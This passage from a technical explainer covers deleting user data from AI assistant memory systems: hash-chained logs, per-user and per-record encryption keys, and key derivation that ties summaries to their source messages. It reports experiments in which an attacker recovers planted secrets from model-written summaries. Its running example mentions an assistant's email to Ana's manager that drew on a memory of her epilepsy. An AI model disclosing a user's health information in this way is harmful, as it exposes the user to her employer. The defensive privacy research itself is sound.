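Changing or removing one row breaks the chain from that point on. Each row also holds the private contents in encrypted form, but the row's hash is calculated using a hash of those contents, not the encrypted data. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted contents but leaves the rest of the row, so the chain can still be verified and still shows what the system decided. Someone who controls the whole database could recalculate every row's hash, so the latest hash has to be stored elsewhere. If the hashes of the contents don't include a secret random value, short contents can still be guessed after they are deleted.

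### Deleting data by destroying its key

To delete data from old backups as well as the live database, an operator can encrypt each user's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the user asks for deletion.

Suppose the operator encrypts Ana's chats with a key used only for her, and the nightly backup copies the encrypted chats. When she closes her account, the operator destroys her key, which makes her chats unreadable in the database and in every backup. The operator has to keep the key out of those backups, or restoring a backup would also restore the key.

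This works only for records that the operator encrypted with her key and stored nowhere else in readable form.

| Record of Ana's conversation | Protected by | After the operator destroys her key |
|---|---|---|
| Chat text | Ana's key | Unreadable |
| Last night's backup of the chat | Ana's key | Unreadable |
| Embedding held by a vector database vendor | The vendor's key | The vendor can still try to invert it |
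| Reasoning trace in a debugging log | Nothing | Readable |
| Memory summary | A key shared by all users | The operator can still read it |

Ana may also want to delete one conversation and keep the others, which a single key per user doesn't allow. *MemTrust* (2026) gives every document, conversation or remembered fact its own key. With billions of entries, the key store itself becomes a large database.

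Separate keys create another problem, because a summary has a different key from the message it came from and stays readable after the message's key is deleted. Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a language model with 7 billion parameters write memories from the conversations. They deleted the messages containing the secrets and gave an attacker every file and all the remaining keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered something about 70 of the secrets. When each record had its own key, the attacker still recovered something about 67, because the model had copied so many of them into its summaries and facts.

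### Keeping track of derived records

To delete everything that came from a message, the operator needs a log of what each derived record came from. Each entry gives the record's identifier, its sources and where it is stored. For Ana's first message, the entries would lead to its embedding and to the memory "Has epilepsy; employer not informed", and from that memory to the reasoning trace of her night-shift request and to the email.

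Ameur and colleagues built these links into the encryption. In their system, LinEra, the key to a derived record depends on the keys to all its sources:

key of summary = hash(key of message 1, key of message 2, …, the summary's own secret)

If the operator destroys the key to message 1, nobody can calculate the key to the summary or to anything written from it. The software doesn't have to find these records first, so old copies in backups become unreadable too. In the same test, the attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets.

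The system has to record which messages influenced each summary. The safe rule is to count everything in the model's prompt, since any of it could have affected the summary. In a test that counted only the three items most similar to the new memory, the attacker could still learn the topic of 13 secrets.

The safe rule deletes a great deal of harmless material. If a user deletes a random share p of her messages, a memory written from f messages survives with a probability of roughly:

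(1 − p)^f

Deleting 1% of all messages leaves a memory based on 4 messages with a 0.99⁴ = 96% chance of survival, and one based on 180, directly or through earlier summaries, with a 0.99¹⁸⁰ = 16% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of the messages erased 3.8% of memories when the model wrote them from four messages at a time, and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries.

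An operator can reduce the damage by writing memories from short excerpts, which also gave better answers in these tests. It can also have the model rewrite the lost memories from the remaining messages. For the session summaries, this restored answer quality to its original level but required an extra model call for each affected session.

The links stay readable in LinEra, along with the size and creation time of each record. After Ana's deletion, the links would still show that she had once written something the assistant used to make several other records. The encryption covers only records that the operator puts into the system, so a trace that a developer copies into a separate debugging log gets neither a link nor a dependent key.

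Deleting every linked record can also destroy evidence. If Ana deletes her first conversation, following the links would erase the reasoning trace and the log of the email to her manager, because both drew on the memory of her epilepsy. An operator that wants to investigate the email has to exempt those two records, store them under a separate key and set a date for destroying that key. The links still let the operator tell Ana exactly which records it has kept.
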